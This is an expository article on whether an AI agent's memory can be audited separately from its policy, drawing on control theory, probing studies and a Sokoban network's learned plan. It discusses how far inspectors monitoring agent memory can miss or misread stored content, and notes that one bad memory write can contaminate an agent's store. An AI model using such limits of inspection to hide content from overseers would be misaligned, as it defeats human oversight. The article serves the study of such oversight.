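# When memory and policy cannot be separated in recurrent and agentic models

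## Memory, policy and what a separate audit would require

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly receives an input and takes an action. A simple thermostat needs only the current temperature, but many agents need information that is missing from their current input. A robot that has turned away from a shelf no longer sees what was on it, and a language model that worked on a bug on Friday starts Monday without Friday's conversation in its input. Such agents need a memory, or persistent state, which they carry from one step or session to the next and can use later. They also need a policy, the rule that turns the current input and the memory into an action. In most modern agents the policy is a trained neural network, and people who want to know what an agent might do next would often like to read the memory without examining the network. How far that can work depends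 on how tightly the memory and the policy are coupled.

### Two functions

Two equations describe one step of an agent with memory:

h′ = f(h, o)

a = π(h, o)

The observation o is the input that arrives at the current step, such as a camera image, a user's message or a program's output. The memory h comes from the previous step. The policy π takes o and h and returns the action a. The memory update f takes the same two inputs and returns h′, the memory for the next step. Because f is applied to its own earlier output, the memory at step 100 can still depend on what the agent observed at step 1, provided f preserved that information at every step in between.

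*Learning Deep Neural Network Policies with Continuous Memory States* (Zhang, McCarthy and colleagues, 2015) writes robot controllers in this form. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) uses an expanded version for agents built on large language models. In this version, the policy also receives the agent's current goals, a retrieval step selects the part of memory the policy sees, and the update takes the action and its result as inputs.

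The memory can be stored in three places. A recurrent network keeps its memory in the hidden state, a fixed-size list of numbers that it updates at each step. The robot arm in Zhang and colleagues' simulations had seven such numbers. A language model can keep its memory as text in the context window, which is the text it takes in when it produces the next word. This can include earlier messages, running summaries and the model's own written reasoning. The memory can also be in an external store of notes, files or database records, from which software copies a selection back into the context window. Deployed systems usually combine the context window with an external store.

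An inspector can also miss memory by not checking everywhere it is stored. Zhang and colleagues noticed that controllers with no memory could "offload" it onto the robot's body, holding the arm at slightly different angles depending on what had happened earlier. In *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found 1.06 bits of information in a compressed readout of a recurrent network's state, on a task that requires two. The rest of the history was in the part of the state that the readout omitted.

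In practice, f and π are seldom separate parts, although the equations make them look that way. The two functions of a recurrent network often share weights, and in many language-model agents one model both writes the notes and acts on them. f and π also share a training signal. In reinforcement learning, that signal is a reward for doing the task well, and it reaches f only through π, so a way of writing memory is good if the policy does well with the result. Reward alone doesn't fix the meaning of h, but designers can fix it in advance, for instance by making h a belief state (the probability distribution over the true situation, given everything observed and done so far).

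The update rule may reveal little about how a model uses its memory. In Zhang and colleagues' design, the policy π outputs memory commands along with motor commands, and the update rule f adds each memory command to the old memory. This f is easy to understand completely, but π determines what to write and what the numbers stand for.

### A corridor with a treasure

The T-maze is the smallest useful example because the agent has to remember only one fact. A corridor ends in a junction, and a treasure lies to the left or right with equal probability. At the first step, the agent sees which side the treasure is on. It then walks past blank walls to the junction, where it has to turn. In the version in *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* (2023), an agent without memory can only guess, so it is right half the time.

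Agent A writes +1 to its memory if it sees the treasure on the left and −1 if it sees it on the right, and otherwise leaves its memory unchanged. At the junction, it turns left if the number is positive and right otherwise. Agent B writes −1 for left and +1 for right, and turns left if the number is negative and right otherwise. No behavioural test can distinguish the two agents, but +1 means left in A and right in B, so copying A's memory into B makes B turn the wrong way.

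The sign is only one of many possible disguises. Take any reversible relabelling g of the memory, and build a new agent with

f*(h, o) = g( f( g⁻¹(h), o ) )

π*(h, o) = π( g⁻¹(h), o ).

If the new agent starts from the relabelled version of the old agent's memory, its memory remains the relabelled version at every later step, so it always takes the same actions as the old agent. For a memory of several hundred numbers, the relabelling g could be any rotation of that space, or a much more complicated transformation. The resulting agents all earn the same task reward.

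Agent C works out its turn as soon as it sees the treasure, and stores +1 for "turn left". Throughout the corridor, its memory holds the same number as A's, and it makes the same turns as A. If the agents also receive a goal, and an operator changes it halfway down the corridor from "reach the treasure" to "avoid the treasure", A turns right because its policy combines the remembered location with the goal at the junction. C used the original goal when it wrote its memory, so it carries out the stored turn and goes left.

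C could be patched by reversing the stored turn whenever the goal flips. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *ALER*, study the choice between updating a stored turn and keeping the original cue in trained agents. In their corridor task, the cue appears only in the first observation, and markers along the way change what it implies; one of them inverts the correct turn. An "online" solution updates the stored turn at each marker, like the patched C. A "deferred" solution keeps the original cue and tracks the markers separately, which is closer to A. With two branches and the inverting marker, the online solution needs two memory states and the deferred one needs four, and both can score perfectly. If the task also includes a marker that resets the correct turn to the one the first cue indicated, every solution has to retain the cue.

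### Encoding, retention and reach

A and B differ in encoding. The content is the same and only the policy's way of reading it gives the number its meaning.

A and C differ in what they store in memory. If some runs begin with the goal "avoid", a stored "turn left" fits both a treasure on the left that C should reach and a treasure on the right that C should avoid. C's memory then doesn't contain the treasure's location, so no decoder can recover it from h alone.

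Li and colleagues measure this dependence on the policy by fixing an expert and finding the least memory needed to reproduce its behaviour. Two histories can share a memory state if the expert acts the same way after both, and would keep doing so after any later events that could follow both. When this rule sorts histories into non-overlapping groups, the minimum memory is the entropy of the groups given the current observation, which is the average number of bits needed to tell which group the agent is in. One of their simulated robots learns early which side to grasp and which slot to use, and then waits. It needs two bits of memory during the wait, then one bit after the grasp and none after the placement.

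The learned memory stores almost nothing about facts that never affect the expert's choices. In another task, the robot handles an object with one of up to 512 hidden masses, and the mass changes how the arm moves but never what the expert decides to do. The learned memory held at most 0.04 bits about the mass. When the researchers instead trained a network to identify the mass in the same environment, the same kind of memory held up to 8.71 bits about it.

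Trained memories can, however, hold much more than the minimum the policy needs. At a stage where one bit was enough, one of Li and colleagues' training recipes left 2.14 bits in memory, including some information about where the object had started. An inspector therefore cannot work out what a memory contains from what the policy needs.

The remaining dependence is reach, which the corridor doesn't reveal because every agent there sees the treasure. *When Do Transformers Shine in RL?* has a second maze in which the agent must first walk left, away from the junction, to a spot where it can see the cue. An agent that heads straight for the junction arrives without having seen the cue, even if its f is identical to that of an agent that took the detour. An agent's actions affect what it observes, and so what enters its memory. An inspector who finds no treasure location in h cannot tell from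 h whether there was no treasure or the agent never looked. In language-model agents the loop is longer because actions also produce the notes. Du warns that one bad write can contaminate the store for many steps.

### Three tests for a separate audit

Overseers already ask for access to memory. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries, lists memory among the components of an agent. According to the trade publication TechInformed, the agencies tell operators to monitor memory interactions and internal reasoning as well as inputs and outputs. AEPD's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), guidance from Spain's data protection authority, treats memory as a distinct vulnerability, with controls such as compartments and strict retention periods. Inspecting memory is appealing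 partly because it is usually small compared with a network of billions of weights, and an inspector can look at it before the next action. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) instead describes audit as reconstructing which records justified a past action, and points out that without a log of where records came from, an inspector sees only the memory's current contents.

In a strictly separate audit, an inspector draws correct conclusions about the memory's content or effects by inspecting the memory, without running or analysing the policy. The difficulty depends on which conclusions the inspector wants to draw.

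The weakest requirement for a separate audit is that the auditor can read the memory's content. The content is encoded, but labelled examples can help decode it. After a few runs with known treasure positions, an auditor can see that A writes +1 for left. This requires no knowledge of π, but each agent needs its own codebook, and perhaps a new one after every round of training. The same procedure applied to C also yields "treasure on the left", which is accurate but leaves out what the number does.

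A harder test is to predict how the memory will affect what the agent does, including in situations the labelled runs did not cover. The memory alone is not enough to pass this test for both A and C, because they hold the same number but turn in opposite directions when the goal changes.

The hardest requirement is to edit the memory and get only the intended change in behaviour. Overwriting A's +1 with −1 works. But overwriting it with 0 to make A forget causes A to turn right every time, rather than hesitate or guess, because its rule is to turn right whenever the number is not positive. A number in memory can also predict behaviour without affecting it. Suppose A keeps a second number that always copies the first, and its policy ignores the copy. In ordinary runs the copy predicts A's turn perfectly, but changing the copy does not change the turn.

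### Decodable and used

The standard tool for reading a memory made of numbers is the probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's internal state. The simplest kind multiplies the state by a learned matrix, adds a constant and picks the likeliest label. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recommends training a second probe on randomly assigned labels and comparing the two accuracies, because a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise.

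Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the fact is decodable. The probe learned its own weights from labels the inspector supplied, and the policy may read the state quite differently or skip that part of it, as A's policy skips the copy. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, called this disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method.

Finding out whether the policy uses a fact takes an intervention, a change to the state followed by a look at the behaviour. Ablation removes something. If a probe reads a yes-or-no fact along a direction w, the edited state

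h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

is the old one with its component along w set to zero, so that this probe can no longer read the fact. Swapping takes the state, or a part of it, from a run where the fact holds and puts it into a run where it does not. If behaviour in the second run shifts towards the first, the transplanted part carries information that the policy uses.

Studies that test both what a probe can decode and what affects the model's output often get different results from the two tests. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) splits a truthfulness probe on Gemma-2-9B, an open language model from Google, into component features. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%. In image models that count objects, *Causality ≠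 Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that middle-layer states strongly affect the answer even though probes can barely decode the count from them. Probes decode the count well from final-layer states, which no longer affect the answer.

A null result from ablation also needs careful interpretation because, as Barez and colleagues note, a redundant copy or another pathway can preserve the behaviour. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read the nesting depth moderately well (a correlation of 0.67 in the harder versions), but removing the depth direction did not reduce accuracy. Blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy on distant pairs by 0.967, compared with 0.014 for blocking attention to a random earlier position.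 Further interventions indicated that the depth and distance directions help determine where the network attends, so the null result does not show that the networks ignore depth.

Even in a toy task, the results from Shchendrigin and colleagues' corridor agents can be interpreted in more than one way. Their network has a recurrent state and a separate set of memory slots. On the hardest combination of markers, it turned correctly in every test run. Probes read the original cue from the slots with an accuracy of 0.85 and from the recurrent state with 0.98, where guessing gives 0.5, but reached only 0.70 on whether the cue was currently inverted. The researchers interpret this pattern as a deferred solution. It would also fit a state that held the cue and the current correct turn, because "inverted" would then be a mismatch between the two, which a linear probe cannot detect. Cutting off the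 policy's access to the slots lowered success by 0.28, so the policy uses them, but that alone does not establish which solution the network learned.

Ablation and swapping both require running the policy, so neither audits the memory separately from the policy. They can establish whether a given reading of the memory predicts and controls behaviour, as in experiments that swap a robot's memory while its present input stays fixed. A later inspector might then rely on that reading without repeating the experiments, but this is justified only if the policy and the situations in which it is used have not changed since.

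## When control theory lets memory and policy be designed apart

Control engineers dealt with coupled memory and policy long before anyone trained a recurrent network. An autopilot receives noisy sensor readings, keeps a summary of past readings, and uses it to steer. Under the separation principle, which holds for one important class of systems, an engineer can design the summary without knowing what the steering is for, and design the steering as if the sensors were perfect. Much of the coupling in trained agents arises because they violate the principle's strict conditions.

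### An estimator and a controller

The classic setting is linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, or LQG. The state x of the system changes linearly, the sensor reports a linear function of the state, and Gaussian noise disturbs both:

x′ = A x + B u + w

y = C x + v

Here u is the action, called the control in control theory, y is the observation, and the noises w and v have covariances W and V. The engineer wants to minimise the expected sum over time of xᵀQx + uᵀRu, where Q sets the penalty for the state x being away from its target of zero, and R sets the penalty for effort.

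The agent's memory consists of a prediction m of the current state and the covariance P of the error in that prediction. When a reading arrives, a Kalman filter corrects the prediction:

K = P Cᵀ (C P Cᵀ + V)⁻¹

x̂ = m + K (y − C m)

The controller then treats the estimate x̂ as if it were the true state:

u = −L x̂, with L = (R + BᵀSB)⁻¹ BᵀSA

Finally, the filter predicts the next state:

m′ = A x̂ + B u

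P′ = A (P − K C P) Aᵀ + W

The matrix S gives the total future penalty from each starting state. For a task that runs indefinitely, S solves the Riccati equation S = Q + AᵀSA − AᵀSB (R + BᵀSB)⁻¹ BᵀSA. The filter does not depend on the penalty weights Q and R, and L can be computed without the noise covariances.

Take a trolley on a track, with A = B = C = 1, V = 1, W = 2.25, Q = 1 and R = 2. The Riccati equation gives S = 2, so L = 0.5. Suppose the prediction is 4 metres with variance 3, and the sensor reads 8 metres. The gain K is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75, so the estimate moves three quarters of the way to the reading, to 7 metres, and its variance falls to 0.75. The controller applies u = −0.5 × 7 = −3.5. The filter then predicts 3.5 metres for the next step, with variance 0.75 + 2.25 = 3.

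If the penalty on effort triples (R = 6), then S = 3, L = 1/3 and the push shrinks to −2.33. The estimate is still 7 metres with variance 0.75. If the sensor gets worse instead (V = 9), the gain falls to 0.25 and the estimate to 5 metres, while L stays at 0.5. An inspector who knows the units can therefore read the trolley's estimated position from memory without knowing L, and needs L only to predict the push.

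The separation works because the control cancels out of the estimation error. Subtracting the prediction from the true next state gives x′ − m′ = A(x − x̂) + w, which does not contain the control u. A push moves the trolley and the prediction by the same amount, so no choice of pushes can make the filter more accurate.

That cancellation is not a complete proof, although some early authors treated it as one. *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (Georgiou and Lindquist, 2011) explains that a nonlinear control law makes the observations non-Gaussian, so a proof must also rule out that such a law extracts more information from them than a linear one could. The usual discrete-time formulation rules this out because it has a delay between reading and acting. Each control depends only on earlier readings, so the filter can subtract its effect and recover what the sensor would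 have reported with no control. Continuous time has no such delay, and the argument can become circular. Georgiou and Lindquist prove the separation principle there for control laws whose feedback loop has exactly one solution for every possible noise path.

### The belief state

Outside the LQG setting, a mean and a covariance may not be enough. The general replacement is the belief state, which control theorists also call an information state. After taking action a and receiving observation o′, the agent updates its belief b by

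b′(x′) ∝ P(o′ | x′) Σₓ P(x′ | x, a) b(x),

where the symbol ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1. The update uses a model of how the world changes and a model of the sensor. It uses the action that the agent took, but not the rule π that chose it.

Suppose a treasure is equally likely to lie left or right, and a glimpse is correct 80% of the time. The agent glimpses "left", decides with probability q to look again, and glimpses "left" a second time. The probability of this history is 0.5 × 0.8 × q × 0.8 if the treasure is on the left and 0.5 × 0.2 × q × 0.2 if it is on the right. Because q appears in both, it cancels, and the belief in "left" is 16/17, or 94%, however likely the agent was to look again.

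The cancellation requires that the decision depended only on what is in the record. Suppose instead that a guide who knows where the treasure is decides whether the agent looks again, and says yes with probability 0.9 when the treasure is on the left and 0.3 when it is on the right. Being allowed a second look is now itself evidence that the treasure is on the left, and the belief that it is there rises to 48/49, or about 98%. An inspector needs to know the guide's policy to compute that number.

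Malikopoulos (2022), in *On Separation Between Learning and Control in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*, proves the general result that when a controller remembers all its observations and actions, the information state given that record does not depend on the control strategy. The information state here covers both a real system and an engineer's imperfect model of it. The engineer can then compute a strategy from the model in advance and learn the information state while the real system runs.

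This separation usually holds in only one direction, however. Kreidl (2025), in *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information*, a term paper written in 2002, points out that the filter does not depend on the cost function or the policy, but that this generally does not make the best policy easier to find. To compare two actions, the designer must work out how each would change the next belief, which requires the filter. The designer can ignore the filter when choosing a policy only in special cases such as LQG.

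A belief state is about the best kind of memory for an audit, but the designer has to build the memory that way. Its numbers are probabilities of stated facts. It also distinguishes an agent that looked and found no treasure, whose belief is confident, from one that never looked and still has its initial belief. Other memories can confuse these two cases.

### One bit of storage

Belief states can also be enormous. A belief about n yes-or-no facts can require 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, and a belief about a continuous state can require infinitely many. An agent with a fixed memory has to discard some information, and what it should discard depends on the reward.

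Suppose an agent sees two independent fair coin flips and must later report how each landed. It earns 10 for getting the first right and 1 for the second, and it can store one bit. If it stores the first result and guesses the second, its expected reward is 10 + 0.5 = 10.5. If it stores the second and guesses the first, its expected reward is 5 + 1 = 6. Storing whether the coins match yields only 5.5. If the two prizes are swapped, the agent should store the second result, even though the coins, sensor and memory haven't changed. With two bits, the agent could store both results and earn 11 with either prize assignment.

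Knowing the reward is not enough to determine what the stored bit means either. A reader might treat the bit as the second coin and always guess heads for the first. The best writer for this reader stores the second coin, because storing the first would lower the expected reward from 6 to 5.5. This reader is also the best one for that writer. Telsang, Djouadi and Charalambous (2025), in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure*, call such a pair "person-by-person optimal", meaning that neither rule can be improved while the other stays fixed. An engineer who started with this pair and improved the writer and the reader in turn would stay at 6 and never reach 10.5.

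The general form of this design problem is the finite-state controller, which has a fixed number of memory states, a rule for moving between them and a rule for acting in each. In the late 1990s, Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling trained agents with an external memory. Each agent could set or clear a bit as one of its actions, and it saw the bits as part of its next observation. The policy therefore both writes and reads the memory, so there is no separate memory rule to inspect.

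A designer can partly separate memory from policy by fixing the compression rule first. In *A Pontryagin Maximum Principle on the Belief Space for Continuous-Time Optimal Control*, Bayer, Ben Naamia and colleagues (2026) include a finite memory whose update rule could in principle be optimised, but they fix that rule by hand. Their numerical method conditions the policy on a sliding window of recent observations. An inspector can say exactly what the window contains, but anything older is lost, however valuable it was.

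Approximate information states allow memory and policy to be partly separated. The memory compresses the history but keeps enough information to predict the reward and the memory's own next value to within a stated error. If these errors are small, planning with the compressed history is guaranteed to lose little reward. But because the memory must be able to predict reward, a designer cannot build it without knowing what the agent is meant to do.

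### What a competent agent has to keep

Belief states are sufficient for acting well, but Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) ask what memory is necessary in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*. Their agent faces several versions of an environment, which they call domains. It sees the current state and its goal, but not which domain it is in. Its memory can be any function of its history, and one shared policy turns the memory and the goal into an action.

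The theorem concerns pairs of domains that meet a demanding condition. For some goal, both domains must have the same bottleneck, a state that every sufficiently good policy reaches at a certain step with probability at least ρ. The domains must have no good actions in common at the bottleneck, and each good action must be worth at least Δ more than any action that is not good. If the domains shared a good action, the agent could take it without knowing which domain it was in.

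Now suppose the agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible for every goal and domain. Let γ be the discount per step and n the latest step at which the bottleneck occurs. Then the distributions of the agent's memory at the bottleneck in the two domains must differ by at least

1 − 2ε / (ρ γⁿ Δ)

in total variation, a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap. The bound has force when ε is less than half of ργⁿΔ. With ρ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 10 and Δ = 1, an agent within 0.09 of the optimum must have memory distributions at least 0.8 apart.

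An agent that often took a wrong action at the bottleneck would lose more than ε, so it must usually take a good action in each domain. But the shared policy gives the same action probabilities whenever the memory and goal are the same. Since no action is good in both domains, the memories must differ.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a fork, where the "up" and "down" controls may be swapped. Agents without memory reached the correct end in 19% of runs, worse than the 50% they would get by committing to either arm. Agents with a recurrent state succeeded in 75 to 78% of runs, and an agent that received the last three steps as input succeeded in 88%. A recurrent agent that was told whether the controls were swapped still scored only 78%, so missing information does not explain all of the recurrent agents' failures.

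When agents first arrived at the fork, a linear probe on their internal states predicted the domain no better than chance, since nothing in the corridor reveals it. When agents with memory returned after trying an arm, the probe was right 97 to 100% of the time. The results from these later visits fit the theorem's idea but do not test its bound, because no agent can be close enough to optimal in both domains for the theorem to apply. Good policies in this world go through the fork once, and on that first arrival an agent's memory contains nothing that distinguishes the domains.

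When the theorem applies, one can infer from an agent's performance that its memory contains a certain fact, whatever the architecture. The theorem does not show how the agent encodes that fact or what else it stores. A second theorem in the same work makes the stronger assumption that the memory is good enough to predict the value of every action for a rich family of test goals. In that case, some decoder can recover from the memory approximately how the world responds to each action.

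### Actions that change what the agent observes

In LQG, pushing the trolley does not affect the quality of the next reading. In many other problems, actions do affect it, as when a robot turns its camera or a doctor orders a test before choosing a treatment. Control theorists call this the dual effect, because one action changes both the state and what the agent will learn about it.

Sattar, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Sub-optimality of the Separation Principle for Quadratic Control from Bilinear Observations*, study a variant of LQG in which the control also scales the sensor's response to the state. In one dimension, the reading is y = (C₀ + C₁u)x + v, where x is the state, u is the control and v is noise. The agent receives this reading only after choosing u. If C₀ is zero, the reading carries information about the state only when u is nonzero. The standard controller sets u to zero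 when its state estimate is zero, so if it starts with that estimate, it receives only noise and its estimate stays at zero forever, even if the real state is drifting away.

A two-step case shows the trade-off in numbers. Let A = B = Q = R = C₁ = 1, with a final cost of x², sensor noise of variance 1, and an initial estimate of 5 with variance 10. The standard LQG controller picks u = −3. Now let C₀ = 3, so that this push makes the sensor's scale factor exactly zero. In Sattar and colleagues' formula, the part of the expected cost that depends on the push is, up to a constant,

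2.5 (u + 3)² + 0.5 / (0.1 + (u + 3)²).

The first term is the penalty for departing from the standard push, and the second is the cost of acting on a poor estimate later. At the standard push, u = −3, they add up to 5. Moving the push by about 0.59 in either direction raises the first term to 0.87 and cuts the second to 1.12, which brings the total down to 1.99. The standard push is therefore a local maximum of the cost, and the two best pushes, one on each side of it, are equally good.

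Given the recorded pushes, the Kalman filter still computes the correct belief, and the calculation uses neither the reward nor the policy. The other half of the principle fails because the controller must now account for how its actions will affect its future memory. For an inspector, this is the dependence on reach. The memory is readable and represents its uncertainty correctly, but which facts are uncertain depends on the policy. Sattar and colleagues also show that the estimation error stays bounded under every policy if a part of the sensor that no control can cancel is enough to track the whole state.

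### Witsenhausen's counterexample

In 1968 Hans Witsenhausen published a two-step problem with linear dynamics, Gaussian noise and quadratic cost in which linear control is not optimal. The only change from LQG is that the second decision-maker does not have the first one's information.

The state x₀ is Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The first controller observes x₀ exactly and adds u₁ to it, producing x₁ = x₀ + u₁ and incurring a penalty of k²u₁². The second controller observes only y = x₁ + v, where v is Gaussian noise with variance 1, and then chooses u₂. This choice carries no penalty of its own, but the pair incurs a penalty of (x₁ − u₂)².

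Researchers usually test their methods at k = 0.2 and σ = 5. If the first controller does nothing, the second controller's best strategy is to scale down its reading, and the expected cost is 25/26, or 0.962. Solving Witsenhausen's equation for the best pair of linear controllers gives 0.960, which is only slightly lower.

Suppose the first controller pushes every positive x₀ to +5 and every negative one to −5, at an average cost of 0.404. The second controller can then tell +5 from −5 almost perfectly despite the noise, so its cost is close to zero and the total is less than half the linear cost. The first controller's action now also communicates the sign of x₀ to the second controller through the state of the system.

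More levels lower the cost because the pushes are shorter. An earlier search by Lee, Lau and Ho found seven levels, at 0, ±6.5, ±13.2 and ±19.9, and showed that tilting the steps slightly lowered the cost further. Telsang and colleagues solved a pair of equations that the optimal strategies must satisfy and found similar levels, with a cost of 0.1712. They also computed a cost of 0.16 for the earlier levels, but they acknowledge that their numerical integration is inexact for these parameters. The lowest costs from numerical searches are just under 0.17.

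Signalling does not always lower the cost. At k = 1 and σ = 1, Telsang and colleagues report a cost of 0.419 for the best linear pair and 0.852 for the two-level scheme.

The exact optimum appears to be unknown as of late 2026. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed decades ago that a discrete version is NP-complete, which helps explain why brute force has not settled it. Recent work includes *The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (2026) and *A Multistage Extension of Witsenhausen's Counterexample with Linear Signaling* (2026). Even if we knew where linear strategies stop being optimal, we would still need to find the best nonlinear pair.

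The counterexample matters for memory because how the second controller should interpret its reading depends on the first controller's policy. For a reading of y = 3, the best estimate of x₁ is 2.9 if the first controller does nothing and 5 under the two-level scheme. Under the seven-level scheme it is about 0.6, because level 0 is much more likely than level 6.5. The sensor and the noise are the same in all three cases.

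This is consistent with the result that a belief is independent of the policy. That result requires a record of what the earlier decision was based on, which the second controller lacks. If it also received x₀ and u₁, the first controller could do nothing, the second could set u₂ = x₀, and the cost would be zero. A single agent that forgets x₀ and u₁ between two steps is in the same position as the two controllers. It has to interpret the effects of its earlier action, and it can do so only by relying on the policy that produced that action.

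### Changing the coordinates

There is one more way in which memory depends on the policy, and it arises even in LQG: the relabelling that gave two of the corridor agents opposite signs. In a linear recurrent network with memory update h′ = Fh + Go and action Mh, the relabelling can be any invertible matrix T. The network then stores Th instead of h, and its weights become

F* = T F T⁻¹, G* = T G, M* = M T⁻¹.

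The new update gives T F T⁻¹(Th) + T G o = T(Fh + Go), which is the old next memory multiplied by T. The new action is M T⁻¹(Th) = Mh, the same as before. With T = −2, the trolley's memory holds −14 instead of 7 and L changes from 0.5 to −0.25, so the push is still −3.5.

This ambiguity is milder than the three failures above. Multiplying by T loses no information and does not reduce reward, and T⁻¹ undoes it in every situation. If the memory has n numbers, an inspector who knows the true values for n linearly independent memory states can solve for T⁻¹ without looking at the weights. By contrast, no decoder can recover a coin that the agent did not store or a reading that it never took. In Witsenhausen's problem, a decoder fitted to one policy of the first controller gives the wrong values for the same signal when that controller uses another policy.

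Nonlinear networks with a fixed architecture have less of this freedom. When each unit applies tanh to its own input, reordering the units or flipping their signs preserves the form of the update, but a general T would mix the units and change that form.

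## A Sokoban-playing network whose memory holds its plan

Researchers have worked out much of what the hidden state represents in a small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, and much of how the network updates and uses it. The hidden state serves as memory and holds the moves the network is about to make.

### The game and the network

In Sokoban, the player walks around a walled grid and pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single bad push can make a level unsolvable. The levels in this research are 10 by 10 squares, including the outer wall, with four boxes and four targets. The network gets a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every move.

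Unlike the agents in the corridor, a Sokoban player sees the whole board at every move, so a belief state would be trivial. An agent that could work out the best move from scratch each time would need no memory. Otherwise, memory is useful for saving earlier computation, such as all or part of a route the agent has already found.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, introduced the network's design, the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM or DRC. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state to keep and how much new material to add. The convolutional version arranges its state as a stack of grids the size of the board, known as channels. It updates each square from the 3×3 block around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board. DRC(3,3) has three such layers and runs all three, in order, three times per move.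 If i is the encoded picture of the board, s the state and f one pass through the layers, the update for one move is

s′ = f( f( f(s, i), i ), i ).

Each layer's hidden state has 32 channels, which makes 96 channels and 9,600 numbers in total. A small output network turns the last layer's hidden state into a move.

The training is model-free, so the network learns from rewards alone, without a simulator of the game or a built-in search routine. After a billion steps of play, DRC(3,3) solved 99% of the standard test levels. It also solved more levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour and counted this benefit from extra time as one sign of it.

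In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained and released their own DRC(3,3), with 1.29 million weights. Six waiting steps raise its solve rate on medium-difficulty levels from 76.6% to 81.3%.

### What the probes found

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for a plan inside another, separately trained DRC(3,3). They used linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. "Never" was a possible answer to both. A probe given only the 32 numbers stored at a square in one layer did far better than one given the same square of the board. When the researchers drew the predictions as arrows, most of the arrows joined into routes from boxes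 to targets. The arrows became more accurate when the network had extra time, and the routes seemed to grow from both ends.

To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long route. They added the probe's "never" vector to the squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the long route. Edits to the agent's path made the network take the long route in 90 to 99% of levels, depending on the layer. Edits to a box's path succeeded in 56 to 81% of levels. Random vectors of similar size succeeded at most 34% of the time.

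In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues used harder, standard levels. They could predict more than 90% of box pushes 50 moves in advance, but their edits were less reliable. Attempts to change the direction of a push worked 49.3% of the time on average, and attempts to change the agent's own movement worked 7.1% of the time. They also looked for signs of search, in which a network forms several plans, evaluates them and keeps the best. Their probe for the value of a plan failed, and they concluded, with low confidence, that the network did not search.

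### The procedure in the weights

*Interpreting learned search* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the 2024 network's weights as well as its activations. It found that 59 of the network's 96 channels, which the researchers call path channels, hold parts of the plan. Twenty mark future box pushes, ten mark future steps by the agent, and 29 mix several directions. A high value at a square in the "box right" channel means the network is going to push a box rightwards off that square. Of the other 37 channels, eight mainly mark targets, eight pick out the next move, and the researchers could not label the remaining 21.

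The network starts its plan from the image of the board. Kernels (small grids of weights that set how much nearby squares contribute to an update) detect boxes and targets and activate the squares next to them. The activation spreads from a box in a direction it could be pushed, and backwards from a target to squares from which a box could arrive.

Other kernels then extend these fragments. If "box right" is active at one square, a forward kernel activates it at the next square to the right, and a backward kernel activates it at the next square to the left. Another set of kernels makes turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. The weights for going straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only when it can no longer go straight. Walls, targets and boxes contribute negative values, which stop a path from running through them.

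The same kernels undo bad paths. On one 20×20 level, the path growing back from the target reached a fork and went up, because the kernels extend paths more strongly in a straight line. It then turned and ran into a wall. The wall produced a strong negative value, the extension kernels carried that value back along the path, and the dead end faded. This let the other branch grow until it met the path coming from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew a route straight through the wall. Across cases from 512 levels, this edit prevented the dead end from fading 85% of the time in channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in channels for imminent ones.

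When two routes remain, the network keeps the stronger one, because the channels for imminent pushes in different directions suppress one another at each square. In a level where "down then right" and "right then down" are equally good, both routes are visible in the state at first. The weights for "down" are slightly larger, so the "right then down" route disappears within two moves. Both routes stay if the connections between the two directions are set to zero.

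Two boxes sometimes have to cross the same square in different directions, one after the other. The network keeps the later push in a separate long-term channel, which covers roughly 10 to 50 moves ahead, and copies it into the short-term channel once the first box has left that square. To act, the network converts box pushes into steps by the agent, picks the step at the agent's current square, and passes it to the output network. The next picture of the board cancels the part of the plan the agent has just carried out.

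The strength of a path therefore acts as a value, which the 2024 probe had failed to find, but it can favor a route that earns less reward. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote two partial routes directly into the hidden state, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network chose the longer route, which had arrived with higher activation, although every extra move reduces the reward. When they left the longer route three squares short, the network chose the shorter one. In ordinary play, the network tends to choose short routes because they usually connect first.

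### How well the account holds up

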